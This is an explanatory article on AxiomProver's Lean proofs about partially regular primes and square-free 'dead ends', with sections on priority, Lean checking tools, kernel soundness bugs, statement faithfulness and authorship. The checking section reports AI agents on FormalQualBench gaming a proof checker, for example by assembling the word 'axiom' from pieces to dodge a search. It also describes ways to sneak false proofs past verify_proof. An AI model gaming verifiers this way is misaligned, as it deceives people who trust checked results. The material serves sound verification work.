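Lean checked the full proof of the main theorem in each of the last two February papers. Both theorems count exceptional numbers, and both have short proofs by standard methods. Nobody seems to have stated the theorem about partially regular primes before, whereas the result about dead ends goes back to the 1940s.

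### Bernoulli numbers and regular primes

The Bernoulli numbers B₀, B₁, B₂, … come from expanding t/(eᵗ − 1) in powers of t, where the coefficient of tⁿ is Bₙ/n!. After B₁ the ones with odd index are all zero, so only even indices matter here. B₂, B₄, B₆ and B₈ are 1/6, −1/30, 1/42 and −1/30, and no prime divides their numerators. The next six are more interesting:

| Index | Bernoulli number | Primes dividing the numerator |
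|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5/66 | 5 |
| 12 | −691/2730 | 691 |
| 14 | 7/6 | 7 |
| 16 | −3617/510 | 3617 |
| 18 | 43867/798 | 43867 |
| 20 | −174611/330 | 283 and 617 |

Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent that is a regular prime. The smallest irregular prime is 37, which divides the numerator of the Bernoulli number B₃₂. Siegel's prediction that about 39% of primes are irregular comes from a simple model. A prime p is regular if it divides none of about p/2 such numerators. If p divided each of them independently with probability 1/p, it would divide none of them about 61% of the time (e to the power −1/2).

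This prediction is far from proved. K. L. Jensen showed in 1915 that there are infinitely many irregular primes. But according to *Irregular primes with respect to Genocchi numbers and Artin's primitive root conjecture* (2018), nobody knew whether there are infinitely many regular ones.

The February theorem doesn't settle that question, because it covers far fewer numerators. For a fixed α > 1/2, each prime p has the limit √p/(log p)^α, rounded down, where log is the natural logarithm. A prime is partially regular if it divides none of the numerators with even index up to its limit. Theorem 1.1 shows that, for some constant C and all large enough X, at most C · X/(log X)^(2α) primes up to X are exceptions. There are about X/log X primes up to X, so the share of exceptions is at most about C/(log X)^(2α − 1), which shrinks to zero as X grows because 2α is greater than 1.

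For a prime near one million and α = 1, the limit is 72, so there are only 36 numerators to check, compared with about 500,000 for full regularity. The irregular prime 691 is partially regular for α = 1, since its limit is 4 and the first numerator it divides is that of B₁₂. The prime 43,867 is not partially regular for α = 1, because it divides the numerator of B₁₈ and its limit is 19.

### The counting argument

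The proof multiplies the first m numerators together and bounds the number of different primes that divide the product. For m = 10, the table shows only seven such primes, from 5 to 43,867. In general, the number is at most a constant times m², for the following reasons.

1. Euler's formula gives the size of each Bernoulli number. The absolute value of B₂ₖ is 2(2k)!/(2π)²ᵏ times a factor close to 1, so its logarithm grows like 2k log k.
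2. The numerator is this value times the denominator, so the proof also needs to know that the denominator is not too large. The von Staudt–Clausen theorem gives it exactly, as the product of all primes q for which q − 1 divides 2k. For B₁₂ these are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13, and their product is 2,730.
3. Adding up the logarithms for k = 1 to m shows that the logarithm of the whole product is at most a constant times m² log m.
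4. A number with r different prime factors is at least r!, so a number n has at most a constant times log n/log log n of them. For the product of numerators, log log n is at least log m once m is large. Dividing m² log m by log m leaves m².

With m = √X/(log X)^α, the product covers all but a few small exceptional primes up to X, and the theorem's bound is a constant times m².

The square root in the theorem comes from this method of counting. If m were much larger than √(X/log X), the bound m² would exceed the number of primes up to X, and the theorem would be trivial. The true number of exceptions is probably far smaller than the bound. Siegel's model predicts fewer than ten exceptions among the 78,498 primes below one million when α = 1.

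### The Lean proof and a second run

More than 1,000 of the roughly 3,500 lines from the main run establish the part of the von Staudt–Clausen theorem that the proof uses. AxiomProver derived this part from scratch, which is impressive in one sense, but a less precise result would have been enough.

It is enough to know a much weaker fact about the denominators, that (n + 1)! · Bₙ is always a whole number. The usual recurrence for Bernoulli numbers expresses (n + 1)Bₙ as a sum of earlier Bernoulli numbers with whole-number coefficients. Multiplying by n! clears the earlier denominators, so the claim follows by induction. The denominator of B₂ₖ is then at most (2k + 1)!, whose logarithm is of order k log k, so Step 3 still works with a larger constant.

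For their internal experiments, Chen and colleagues gave AxiomProver a large Lean library on the prime number theorem (there are about X/log X primes up to X), but the proof did not need it. In one of these experiments, the system found that the constant C = 10 works for every α > 1/2. The team added this to the paper as a remark and posted the Lean files in a separate folder. The second proof derives the fact it needs directly, without using the full von Staudt–Clausen theorem.

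Unsurprisingly, one constant works for every α, because the bound of a constant times m² doesn't involve α. The number 10 is new, though far from the best possible. The paper's product includes indices up to 2m, but only those up to m matter. Leaving out the rest and using sharper standard estimates in steps 1 to 4 gives any constant above 1/8, for large enough X.

The size of the constant matters because powers of logarithms grow slowly. With C = 10 and α = 0.6, the bound exceeds the number of primes up to X until X has more than 43,000 digits.

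Axiom Math's blog post on the theorem, *Primes*, however, lists the prime number theorem among the tools AxiomProver had to use, and credits Mathlib with the infrastructure for it. This is probably a mistake, or at least misleading. The bound on the exceptions does not depend on how many primes there are up to a given limit. That number is needed only to get from "few exceptions" to "almost all primes", and Chebyshev's cruder nineteenth-century estimate is enough for that.

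### The corollaries

The paper uses Theorem 1.1 to draw conclusions about class groups. Adding the p-th roots of unity (the complex solutions of zᵖ = 1) to the ordinary fractions produces a larger number system, in which whole numbers may no longer factor uniquely into primes. The system's class group measures how badly unique factorization fails. The part of this group connected with p splits into p − 1 pieces called eigenspaces, half of them odd and half even.

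Two cited theorems connect these pieces to the Bernoulli numbers:

- The Herbrand–Ribet theorem states that the odd piece numbered p − 2k is trivial exactly when p does not divide the numerator of B₂ₖ.
- Leopoldt's reflection principle implies that when this odd piece is trivial, so is the even piece numbered 2k.

So for almost every prime, the even pieces with numbers up to the limit are trivial. The Kummer–Vandiver conjecture predicts that every even piece is trivial for every odd prime. The paper calls its corollary a partial Vandiver theorem. For a prime near one million and α = 1, the corollary covers only 36 of about 500,000 even pieces. The paper also derives consequences for p-adic L-functions, algebraic K-groups and congruences between modular forms.

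None of these corollaries is in Lean, and the authors state clearly in the paper that they did not ask AxiomProver to prove the theorems of Herbrand, Ribet or Leopoldt. The result has links with Fermat's Last Theorem, but the authors cited all the deep theory from the literature. AxiomProver proved an elementary estimate about the sizes and prime factors of certain whole numbers.

### In what sense was this an open problem?

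Axiom Math introduces the statement as "an open problem rooted in the deepest soil of number theory", under a subtitle that mentions "a 350-year-old question". Later in the post, Axiom describes the theorem more modestly as "inspired by a question". The old questions are those of Fermat, Kummer and Vandiver, and Theorem 1.1 answers none of them.

The estimate seems to appear for the first time in the paper that proves it. The paper sets its own limit and bound, calls the statement a conjecture in the abstract, and describes the methods as standard for experts in analytic number theory. The problem was open in the sense that nobody had published a proof, but there is no sign that anyone had tried to find one, so the lack of a proof is not evidence that it was difficult.

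Timothy Chow made a similar point about Fel's conjecture in the forum thread that Nguyễn began. Chow argued that a problem's difficulty is usually very hard to judge until many people have attempted it, and that a short solution doesn't prove the problem was easy. Fel had at least published his conjecture and worked on it for some time. For partially regular primes, there is even less evidence of the problem's difficulty, apart from the proof. The proof's one good idea, counting the prime factors of a product, is common in number theory.

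One advantage of testing AxiomProver on a self-posed problem is that no proof was in print, so it is unlikely to have learned one in training. It produced a complete proof from the statement alone. "New estimate" is a fairer description than "open problem", but a reliable way of proving new estimates would still be very useful to number theorists, who often need several in a single paper.

### Dead ends

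The dead-ends problem grew out of a puzzle about walking to infinity. The walk starts at a prime, and each step adds a digit to make another prime. The puzzle is whether the walk can continue for ever. Popescu, Siktar and Wattanawanichkul (2020), working in a larger student research group, studied this question with random models. They also studied it for square-free numbers, where walking is much easier because about 61% of all whole numbers are square-free, while the share of primes shrinks to zero.

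A dead end is a square-free number N from which the walk can't continue. In base b, appending the digit d to N gives bN + d, so N is a dead end if bN + d has a square factor for every digit d. In base 2, the smallest example is 22. It is square-free, but its two extensions, 44 = 4 · 11 and 45 = 9 · 5, are not.

AxiomProver used inclusion–exclusion to find the share of dead ends. This method counts things that lack several properties by adding and subtracting counts of things that have some of them. In base 2, the calculation starts with all square-free N, then subtracts those for which 2N is also square-free and those for which 2N + 1 is. Numbers for which both are square-free get subtracted twice, so they are added back once.

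| Numbers that must be square-free | Share of whole numbers N | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| N | 60.793% | + |
| N and 2N | 40.528% | − |
| N and 2N + 1 | 48.395% | − |
| N, 2N and 2N + 1 | 32.263% | + |
| **Dead ends** | **4.133%** | |

Each share is a product with one factor per prime. In the third row, the square of 2 can divide N but not 2N + 1, which is odd, so it rules out one of the four possible remainders of N on division by 4 and leaves a factor of 3/4. The square of an odd prime p rules out two of the p² possible remainders, one because of N and one because of 2N + 1, which leaves 1 − 2/p². Multiplying 3/4, 7/9, 23/25 and so on gives 48.395%.

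The final figure agrees well with a direct count. The four dead ends up to 100 in base 2 are 22, 58, 62 and 94.

The general formula has the same form. For each set S of digits, let νₚ(S) be the number of remainders on division by p² that make N, or bN + d for some d in S, divisible by p². The share of dead ends is

Σ (−1)^|S| · Π (1 − νₚ(S)/p²),

where |S| is the number of digits in S, the sum is over all sets of digits and the product is over all primes. In base 10 there are 1,024 sets. The paper reduces the calculation to 22 products by noticing that, for primes from 7 upwards, the factor depends only on the size of S and on whether S contains 0.

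The paper must also prove that the formula holds when infinitely many primes are taken into account. For N up to X, it treats the primes up to about √(log X) exactly, using the Chinese remainder theorem to combine the conditions for different primes. The squares of larger primes can affect a share of the numbers that is at most a constant times 1/√(log X), which shrinks to zero as X grows.

Reading problem.lean is particularly important here because it contains the answer that AxiomProver computed, as Chen and colleagues note in the repository. If the file had defined the answer as the limiting share of dead ends, Lean would have accepted a proof that the limit exists, and nobody would have learned its value. The paper's explicit formula avoids this problem. It also follows a standard method, inclusion–exclusion, which a number theorist who saw the question would probably have tried first.

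### Why dead ends are so rare in base 10

In base 10 the share is about 1.317 × 10⁻⁹, or one number in 760 million. The random model predicted 5.218 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 19,000, which is about 40,000 times too high.

The model treats the ten extensions of N as independent, each with a 39.2% chance of having a square factor. The probability that all ten have one is then 0.392¹⁰, or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by the 60.8% chance that N itself is square-free gives the prediction.

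But the extensions are ten consecutive numbers, and one square can divide only a few of them. If N is even, 4 divides the extensions ending in 0, 4 and 8. If N leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, then 25 divides the extension ending in 5. Because N is not a multiple of 9, the square 9 divides exactly one of the ten. The square of 7 or of any larger prime is at least 49, so it divides at most one.

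In the most favourable case, these small squares rule out five extensions. Each of the other five must be divisible by the square of a different prime, and the smallest available primes are 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. A rough calculation suggests that nearly nine in ten base-10 dead ends arise this way. Walks along square-free numbers are therefore even less likely to get stuck than the model implied.

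### Mirsky's earlier theorem

After Chen and colleagues posted the first version of the paper, the number theorist Kannan Soundararajan told them that Leon Mirsky had obtained the result in 1947. Their repository did not mention Mirsky at first, but they later added a notice at the top that gives him priority and credits Soundararajan with the information. The paper now cites Mirsky's 1947 note.

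Mirsky studied patterns of numbers without square factors, or more generally without r-th-power factors. In *Generalizations of a Problem of Pillai*, Mirsky traces the problem to 1936, when S. S. Pillai found how often the numbers n + k₁, …, n + kₛ are all square-free for fixed shifts k₁ to kₛ. Mirsky's 1947 note extended this result to r-th-power factors and made the estimate more accurate.

This summary of the 1947 theorem doesn't quite match the dead-ends problem, which concerns N and 10N + d rather than n plus various shifts, though the 1947 note may contain more than Mirsky's later summaries mention. The gap is small either way. Mirsky notes in *On the frequency of pairs of square-free numbers with a given difference* that a similar method works for pairs such as q₁n + k₁ and q₂n + k₂, which include N and 10N + d. Extending this to the formula for dead ends requires handling more digits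 and adding the inclusion–exclusion step, but no new idea.

The older estimates are also sharper. Each estimate is a constant times X plus an error, and a smaller error makes the formula accurate at smaller values of X.

| Source | Size of the error for numbers up to X |
|---|---|
| Pillai, 1936 | X/log X |
| Mirsky, 1947, for square-free numbers | slightly more than X^(2/3) |
| Dead-ends paper, 2026 | X/√(log X) |

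In base 10 the main term is only 1.3 billionths of X. Ignoring constants, an error of X^(2/3) falls below the main term once X has 27 digits, whereas an error of X/√(log X) does so only once X has about 250 quadrillion digits. The share of dead ends is unaffected because both errors become negligible in the limit, but the new proof gives a weaker error bound than the old method.

Mirsky's work was not hard to find for someone who knew what to look for. *On the distribution of k-free numbers and r-tuples of k-free numbers* (Tsvetkov, 2019) gives an overview of the field and lists the 1947 note among its 67 references. But a search for "dead ends" or "digit walks" would probably have missed it, because the older papers use neither phrase. The question had come from a different part of mathematics, and it took a specialist to recognize it.

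In Nguyễn's thread, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard defended short AI proofs of open problems in general. He wrote that, whatever one thinks of their difficulty, humanity didn't seem to know the answer before and now it does. This is a good defence of the proof of Fel's conjecture, but it doesn't apply to dead ends, because the answer was already available to anyone who could connect the question with Mirsky's work.

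### What Lean can't tell about priority

Whether the kernel accepts a proof does not depend on the theorem's age or on what is in the literature. In the file on partially regular primes, for example, the kernel accepted AxiomProver's derivation of the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which dates from 1840, in the same way as it accepted Theorem 1.1, which is new.

A search of Mathlib would help only a little. Mathlib contains a small part of published mathematics, and even a theorem in the library can be stated formally in many ways that look different. To find Mirsky's note, a person or an AI system would have had to restate the dead-ends problem as a question about several numbers being square-free at once, then search ordinary papers for that question. In the files they gave AxiomProver, the authors asked for a formula and a proof, not a literature search.

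The same uncertainty applies to partially regular primes, where the evidence that the result is new is the authors' statement that it is, to the best of their knowledge. They could have said the same about dead ends in good faith before they heard from Soundararajan. The short proof is a reason for some caution, since someone may have made the same count while proving something else.

So far nobody seems to have announced an earlier proof. *Density of Vanishing of Certain Eigenspaces of Cyclotomic Class Groups* (September 2026), on a closely related subject, cites the February paper as a preprint. It also cites older work by Osburn on vanishing eigenspaces and by Shen on "a density theorem", which would be sensible places to start looking for an earlier proof.

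## How the Lean files were checked, and what a check leaves open

Anyone who wants to rely on one of AxiomProver's pairs of files, problem.lean and solution.lean, should check four things:

1. solution.lean compiles, which means that Lean reports no errors and its kernel has accepted the proofs in the file.
2. The proof contains no `sorry`.
3. The proof uses only the three standard axioms. In the parity file, for example, the command `#print axioms main_theorem` lists the axioms behind the main theorem.
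4. The theorem in solution.lean is the one in problem.lean, with the same definitions.

The fourth check is easy to overlook. Suppose solution.lean repeated the parity identity word for word, but defined the count Nₖ(n) as Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n). The proof would then be almost immediate and would pass the first three checks, but it would prove nothing about the number of pairs.

### Who has checked what

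Chen and colleagues report the results of all four checks only for the parity identity, in the July 2026 version of the paper. They used AXLE, Axiom's own checking service. For the other three proofs, they write only that they "developed and verified" them using Lean 4.26.0.

Axiom very probably ran the full set of checks on those proofs too, since it used AXLE in its work on at least two of them. Schneidman and colleagues don't mention the third proof, which is about dead ends.

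| Proof | Checks the authors report | Checks by others |
|---|---|---|
| Parity identity | All four, with AXLE | A programmer built the files in February, and a forum user probably ran the proof too. |
| Fel's conjecture | "Verified", without details | Two forum users ran the proof, and Lean's package index shows that an updated version compiles. |
| Partially regular primes | "Verified", without details | None known |
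| Dead ends | "Verified", without details | None known |

The forum users were Adam Topaz and Bryan Wang, in the thread that Nguyễn began. A reply there linked to the wrong paper, so Topaz first tested the wrong code, which was probably the parity proof. He reduced its imports to seven, and their topics fit the parity identity. They include sums over finite sets, intervals of natural numbers and remainders.

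Topaz and Wang had to run Lean on the Fel proof to reduce its imports, so the thread is good independent evidence that the proof compiles. Neither mentioned checking the axioms or comparing the proof with problem.lean.

Anyone who repeats these checks should start with the original Lean version, because a February file that fails under a newer version may still contain a correct proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that when researchers moved several collections of proofs to one common version of Lean and Mathlib, they lost 20% of the theorems about sphere packing, 11% of a set of Putnam solutions and 67% of a set of International Mathematical Olympiad solutions. In the human-written Carleson project, 222 of 4,898 theorems broke. Longer proofs were more likely to break.

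### What AXLE checks

AXLE has two tools for checking Lean proofs. The simpler one, `check`, compiles a file and reports the errors. Its `okay` field can be misleading because, as Xin and colleagues explain in the documentation, it is true for any file that compiles, even one containing `sorry`. The stricter tool, `verify_proof`, takes both the formal statement and the proof. It is free and works in a browser, so readers don't need to install Lean.

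According to Xin and colleagues, `verify_proof` rejects a proof in any of these cases:

- It contains `sorry`.
- It uses an axiom other than the three standard ones.
- Its theorem does not match the one in the formal statement.
- It contains declarations marked `unsafe`, which can bypass the kernel.

Two example files compile but fail this test. In the first, a command named `totally_safe_decl` declares a new axiom, which the file then uses to prove that 1 = 2. The second redefines the square root of r as r and proves that √4 = 4.

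AI coding agents have used the first trick in practice. On the FormalQualBench benchmark, they submitted proofs that compiled only because of similar workarounds. One submission built the word "axiom" by joining "ax" and "iom", so searching the file for "axiom" would have found nothing.

However, `verify_proof` has a gap that its developers acknowledge. Lean keeps the definitions and theorems it has accepted in a store called the environment. A Lean file can contain programs that run during compilation and add declarations to the environment with the kernel's checks switched off. `verify_proof` doesn't recheck the environment from scratch. Xin and colleagues show that it accepts a "proof" of False made this way, and anything can be proved from False.

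In *verify_proof*, the tool's documentation, Axiom Math calls this a known limitation that it does not expect to address, and recommends other tools for untrusted code.

### Stricter checkers

Three other tools close this gap by replaying the proof, which means sending each declaration through the kernel again. Xin and colleagues measured the times in the table on 1,000 user requests to AXLE.

| Tool | Replays the proof | Compares it with a separate statement | Median time |
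|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE's `verify_proof` | No | Yes | 0.97 seconds |
| lean4checker | Yes | No | Not tested |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Yes | 10.1 seconds |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes | 95.7 seconds |

lean4checker can show that a file contains a genuine proof of something, but a person must still check that it is the right theorem. Since version 4.28.0 it has been part of Lean itself, under the name leanchecker. SafeVerify uses the same replay on both files and also checks the axioms, as its entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, explains.

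Comparator comes from Lean's developers, and Lean's reference manual recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious. The user writes a short configuration file that names the statement file, the proof file, the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms. According to Comparator's entry in Reservoir, the user can also turn on nanoda, an independently written kernel, so that a bug in one kernel is less likely to let an invalid proof pass. The sample configuration leaves nanoda off.

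Chen and colleagues give the command for running the Fel repository's Comparator set-up on a Linux machine, `lake env comparator comparator.json`, but do not report the result. Readers can check the configuration file before running it to see whether nanoda is on.

Axiom has also offered Comparator through a test version of AXLE. The documentation, Axiom Math's *comparator*, says it supports only Lean 4.21.0, so it may not work on files written for 4.26.0.

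In the test of 1,000 requests, AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 that Comparator finished within ten minutes. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that the other two accepted, but only because of how Lean names private helper lemmas. `verify_proof` therefore made no known mistakes.

Of the 938 agreements, 880 were rejections, so only the 58 proofs that both tools accepted show whether AXLE lets bad proofs through. Finding no errors among those 58 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%.

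Xin and colleagues argue that AXLE's users are cooperative, so the gap rarely matters. This is reasonable for proofs that people write, but less so for proofs from AI models trained against a checker, as the FormalQualBench submissions suggest. Running Comparator on the four finished proofs would take little effort, and the results would be worth publishing.

### Bugs in Lean itself

Even the strictest of these tools relies on a kernel, and the kernel can have soundness bugs, which let someone prove a false statement. People and AI systems found several of these bugs in Lean in the summer of 2026.

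Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, from 22 July, explain that a malicious program could use it to trick the kernel, but only while running in the same process. Comparator was not affected.

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, that claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The file contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to their own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug worked even against Comparator, according to Lean's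 notes for version 4.32.2.

Version 4.33.0, from 10 August, fixed several more soundness bugs, and Lean's notes list one of them as also affecting users of Comparator. Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three further ways to prove False. The fixes are described in Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, from 14 September. A second kernel would have stopped most of these attacks, but not all:

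| Flaw | Would a second kernel have helped? |
|---|---|
| Nested definitions (July) | Usually. nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit it and a separate nanoda bug together. |
| Stored results that depended on the order of earlier queries (September) | Yes, nanoda catches the known exploits. |
| A faulty test of whether something is a proposition (September) | Not nanoda, which accepted the false proof too. Another checker, lean4lean, probably did not have the bug. |
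| An overflowing counter in memory management (September) | Yes, if the second kernel does not run on Lean's own runtime. |

The security firm Trail of Bits found a different kind of flaw, outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how a bug in a function for cutting up strings makes Lean show check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug affects every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

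The February runs used Lean 4.26.0, which predates all these fixes, so it had the string bug and probably some of the kernel bugs. These bugs are very unlikely to have affected the results. The three September bugs, for example, need deliberately constructed input, whereas the February theorems have short proofs by standard methods that a mathematician can check on paper.

The proof of Fel's conjecture has some extra protection because a repaired kernel has accepted it. Its updated files compile under Lean 4.34.0-rc2, which is dated 21 August in Lean's notes, after the July fixes. Moving the other three proofs to a current version, or checking them with nanoda, would give them similar protection.

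### Does problem.lean state the right theorem?

Even a perfect kernel couldn't establish that the Lean statement matches the original problem, and neither can the tools above. They compare solution.lean with problem.lean, but AxiomProver wrote both files. If it misstated the problem in problem.lean, solution.lean could match that file and still prove the wrong theorem.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the risk with a familiar theorem, that a continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval with its endpoints) attains its maximum. A faithful version must assume that the set is not empty and state that some point x has a value at least as large as that of every point y. There are two easy ways to get this wrong:

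- Leave out the assumption that the set is not empty. The statement is then false, because an empty set has no points.
- Swap the order, so that for every y there is some x with a value at least as large. The statement is then trivial, because x can be y itself.

A completed proof rules out misstatements that make the theorem false, since nobody can prove a false statement without exploiting a bug. It doesn't rule out misstatements that make the theorem easier or change it into a different true theorem, so those are the ones to look for in problem.lean.

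The theorem about partially regular primes could be misstated in a similar way. It should state that one constant C works for all large X. If the file allowed a different C for each X, the theorem would be trivial, because a large enough C would always exist. The infinite products in the dead-ends file also need checking, because Mathlib assigns the value 1 to an infinite product that doesn't converge, so a formula can look meaningful when it isn't. Chen and colleagues prove in the paper that their products do converge.

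For the parity identity, readers can also test the definitions on small cases. Adding `#eval countingFunctionN 11 3` after the definitions should print 1, the count in the worked example for k = 11 and n = 3. The other three papers do not print their formal statements. Their authors worked from the Lean files when writing the papers, so they would probably have noticed a badly wrong statement, but they do not describe a separate check.

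### How often AI systems misstate theorems

No published error rate exists for AxiomProver's formal statements. Recent studies of other systems give very different figures, partly because the systems and problems differ so much.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests eight systems on 227 university-level statements. It counts a translation as faithful if it compiles and two AI judges from different model families both approve it. In the best-documented result, an agent that could use Lean and other tools produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements. The judges accepted translations for only 57.7% of the statements, so they rejected about a third of those that compiled. Some of the rejected translations were probably correct, because the judges tended to be too strict. On a random sample, their verdicts matched the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

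The study also found that most of the agent's improvement in compiling came from access to Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled were not accepted as faithful. An agent that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it may end up with one that means something different from the original.

Newer models do much better. One of the two judges accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 in a single attempt. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

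The system in *Paper2Lean* (2026) is closer to what AxiomProver did in February because it also writes both statements and proofs. Four experts in mathematical optimization compared 494 finished items from 20 research papers with the originals and judged 473 (95.7%) faithful. The other 21 all had valid Lean proofs with no `sorry`. The system was allowed to revise statements while working on the proofs, so it could add an assumption that makes a proof possible. It is unclear from the February papers whether AxiomProver could do the same.

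These rates can't be applied directly to the February results, but they show why someone should read the files. If each statement had a 95.7% chance of being faithful, independently of the others, three statements would all be faithful about 88% of the time. If the chance were 81%, all three would be faithful about 53% of the time. Having a person check the statements should improve those odds considerably.

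*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues more generally that no AI translator can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical language. If an AI changes "odd" to "prime", for example, and the new statement is provable, Lean won't catch the change. This is a good reason not to trust a translator blindly, but people can still check a particular statement, which is usually much less work than checking the proof.

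People make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalized statements from 50 papers by hand, reviewed them, and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. In another seven cases, they found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. By October 2026, the FormalConjectures collection had 3,604 statements and had needed 511 corrections of this kind.

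The *Annals* dataset also separates writing the formal statements from proving them, whereas AxiomProver did both in February. People wrote and published the statements before AI systems tried to prove them, so AxiomProver could not make the theorems easier by choosing the wording. By 2 October it had proofs for 40 of the 50, the most of any system. For the February results, an easy substitute would be to run the same kind of AI audit on the four problem.lean files and have a mathematician review anything it finds.

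## How the Lean files became papers, and how mathematicians judged them

A computer can verify a theorem from a Lean file that doesn't show mathematicians why the theorem is true or why it matters. So after AxiomProver finished, people wrote an ordinary paper about each result. In the paper on Fel's conjecture, Chen and colleagues state that they wrote it "without the use of AI", and the parity paper contains the same statement.

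### From code to paper

The papers give little detail about how they were written. Those on Fel's conjecture and partially regular primes were each written with the Lean proof as a reference, and were meant to give a streamlined argument that people could follow without reading code. Comparing the papers with the Lean files gives a better idea of what this involved.

Turning the Lean files into papers partly meant cutting material, because a paper can cite facts that a Lean file has to prove. The proof of the von Staudt–Clausen theorem takes up much of the Lean file on partially regular primes, but Chen and colleagues just refer the reader to a textbook exercise.

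The authors also added a good deal of material that nobody had asked AxiomProver for. The Fel paper has three worked examples and a long passage on where else Fel's polynomials Tₙ appear: in a formula for the number of ways to pay an amount with given coins, in a recursion involving the "zig-zag numbers" (which come from expanding sec x + tan x), and in series that Ramanujan studied. The proof uses none of this material, which is there to persuade readers that the polynomials are worth knowing about. That is a normal part of a mathematics paper but not of a Lean file.

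For the parity conjecture, the authors had more to start from because AxiomProver had already reformulated the problem in the discovery phase. They mainly added the geometry and the consequences for it.

### Where the printed and checked proofs differ

Lean checked solution.lean, not the paper, and the two arguments are not always the same.

The parity identity is the clearest case. In print, Chen and colleagues assume that n and k share no factor greater than 1, which ensures that k never divides nb for the values of b in the sum. The Lean proof doesn't use this assumption, so it must also cover the case where k divides nb. Chen and colleagues mention in a remark that the identity holds without the assumption, but they don't print a proof. The missing case is easy because, if k divides nb, no pair in the count starts with b, and the b-th terms of the two sums are equal.

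The proof in the paper on partially regular primes uses the prime number theorem to limit how many different prime factors a number can have, but AxiomProver's second proof did not use the theorem. Axiom Math's blog post names the theorem among AxiomProver's tools, perhaps because whoever wrote the post was looking at the paper.

People can also introduce mistakes that aren't in the Lean file. The version of the Fel paper that thanks the referees seems to define the alternating sums Cᵣ with the wrong sign. For coins of 3 and 5, the definition gives −15ʳ, while the worked example and the proof both use 15ʳ, which is correct. Like the probable misprint in the formula for K₃, this doesn't affect the theorem, but it could confuse someone who starts from the definition.

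For Fel's conjecture, partially regular primes and dead ends, a gap in the printed argument would not put the main theorem in doubt, as long as problem.lean states the theorem correctly. The printed text of the parity paper, however, contains the only proof that the sum Fₖ(a) has the right parity, so careful human reading mattered more there than for the other three.

### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically and don't say who did what. The preprints on Fel's conjecture and partially regular primes keep the alphabetical order but mark each of their 21 authors with a role. In both, the five "mathematical contributors" are Evan Chen, Kenny Lau, Seewoo Lee, Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang. Letong Hong and Shubho Sengupta are the principal investigators, and the other 14 are engineering contributors, as are Lau and Zhang.

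The journal article on Fel's conjecture lists only the five mathematical contributors as authors. Ken Ono's page at the University of Virginia cites it as the work of Chen and colleagues. According to Ono's CV, the same five people wrote the journal article on partially regular primes.

The July version of the parity paper also has five authors: Dawei Chen of Boston College, who brought the conjecture to Ono, and Evan Chen, Lau, Ono and Zhang, who all work at Axiom. The engineers are named in the acknowledgements. Quentin Gendron, who posed the conjecture with Dawei Chen, is not an author. Leonid Fel is not an author of the Fel paper either, although he is thanked in it for discussions.

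The papers don't explain why the engineers are listed as authors on two preprints but not on the journal articles. The reason may just be mathematical custom, since people who write computer algebra software get a citation or thanks, rather than authorship, when someone uses it to prove a theorem. That custom fits less well here, because the software found the proof. The published article lists the mathematicians who chose the problem and explained the solution as authors, but not most of the people who built AxiomProver.

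None of the papers lists AxiomProver as an author. They credit it in the abstract and the appendix, which leads to some odd wording. The parity abstract introduces the argument with "We prove this hypothesis", then says in the next sentence that AxiomProver obtained the proof. "We" makes sense if authorship means responsibility, since people, unlike a program, can be held to account for answering a referee, correcting a mistake or giving priority to Mirsky.

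### Peer review and publication

Axios reported in May that five leading journals had accepted papers with AxiomProver's proofs, but it did not name the papers or the journals. A September 2026 copy of Ono's CV lists most of them.

| Paper | Authors of the preprint | Authors in the journal | Journal and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel's conjecture | 21 | 5 | *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, published |
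| Partially regular primes | 21 | 5 | *Archiv der Mathematik*, accepted |
| Parity conjecture | 5 (July version) | 5 | *Quarterly Journal of Mathematics*, accepted |
| Dead ends | 21 | None | Not submitted |

For the two papers marked as accepted, the source is Ono's CV rather than a journal, and the CV omits Lee as an author of the Fel paper. But Ono gives a volume and article number for that paper, which anyone can look up, and Axiom's blog post on partially regular primes now has a link labelled "Journal".

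The CV lists four later Axiom papers as accepted or published: one on Ramanujan's tau function in *Indagationes Mathematicae*, one on Chebyshev quotients in *Advances in Applied Mathematics*, one on partition polynomials in the *Annals of the Academy of Romanian Scientists*, and one on Kaprekar dynamics in the *Journal of Integer Sequences*.

It is not certain which five papers Axios meant. The Kaprekar paper dates from June, which is too late, so six candidates remain. If Ono's list is complete, at least two of the three February papers must be among the five. The parity paper is the doubtful one, because the version with thanks to a referee is dated 7 July, six weeks after the Axios report. But *AxiomProver-generated math papers accepted by peer-reviewed journals*, from the news aggregator Backlist, lists algebraic geometry as one of the five papers' subjects, and the parity paper fits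 that description best of the six candidates. All three February papers were probably included.

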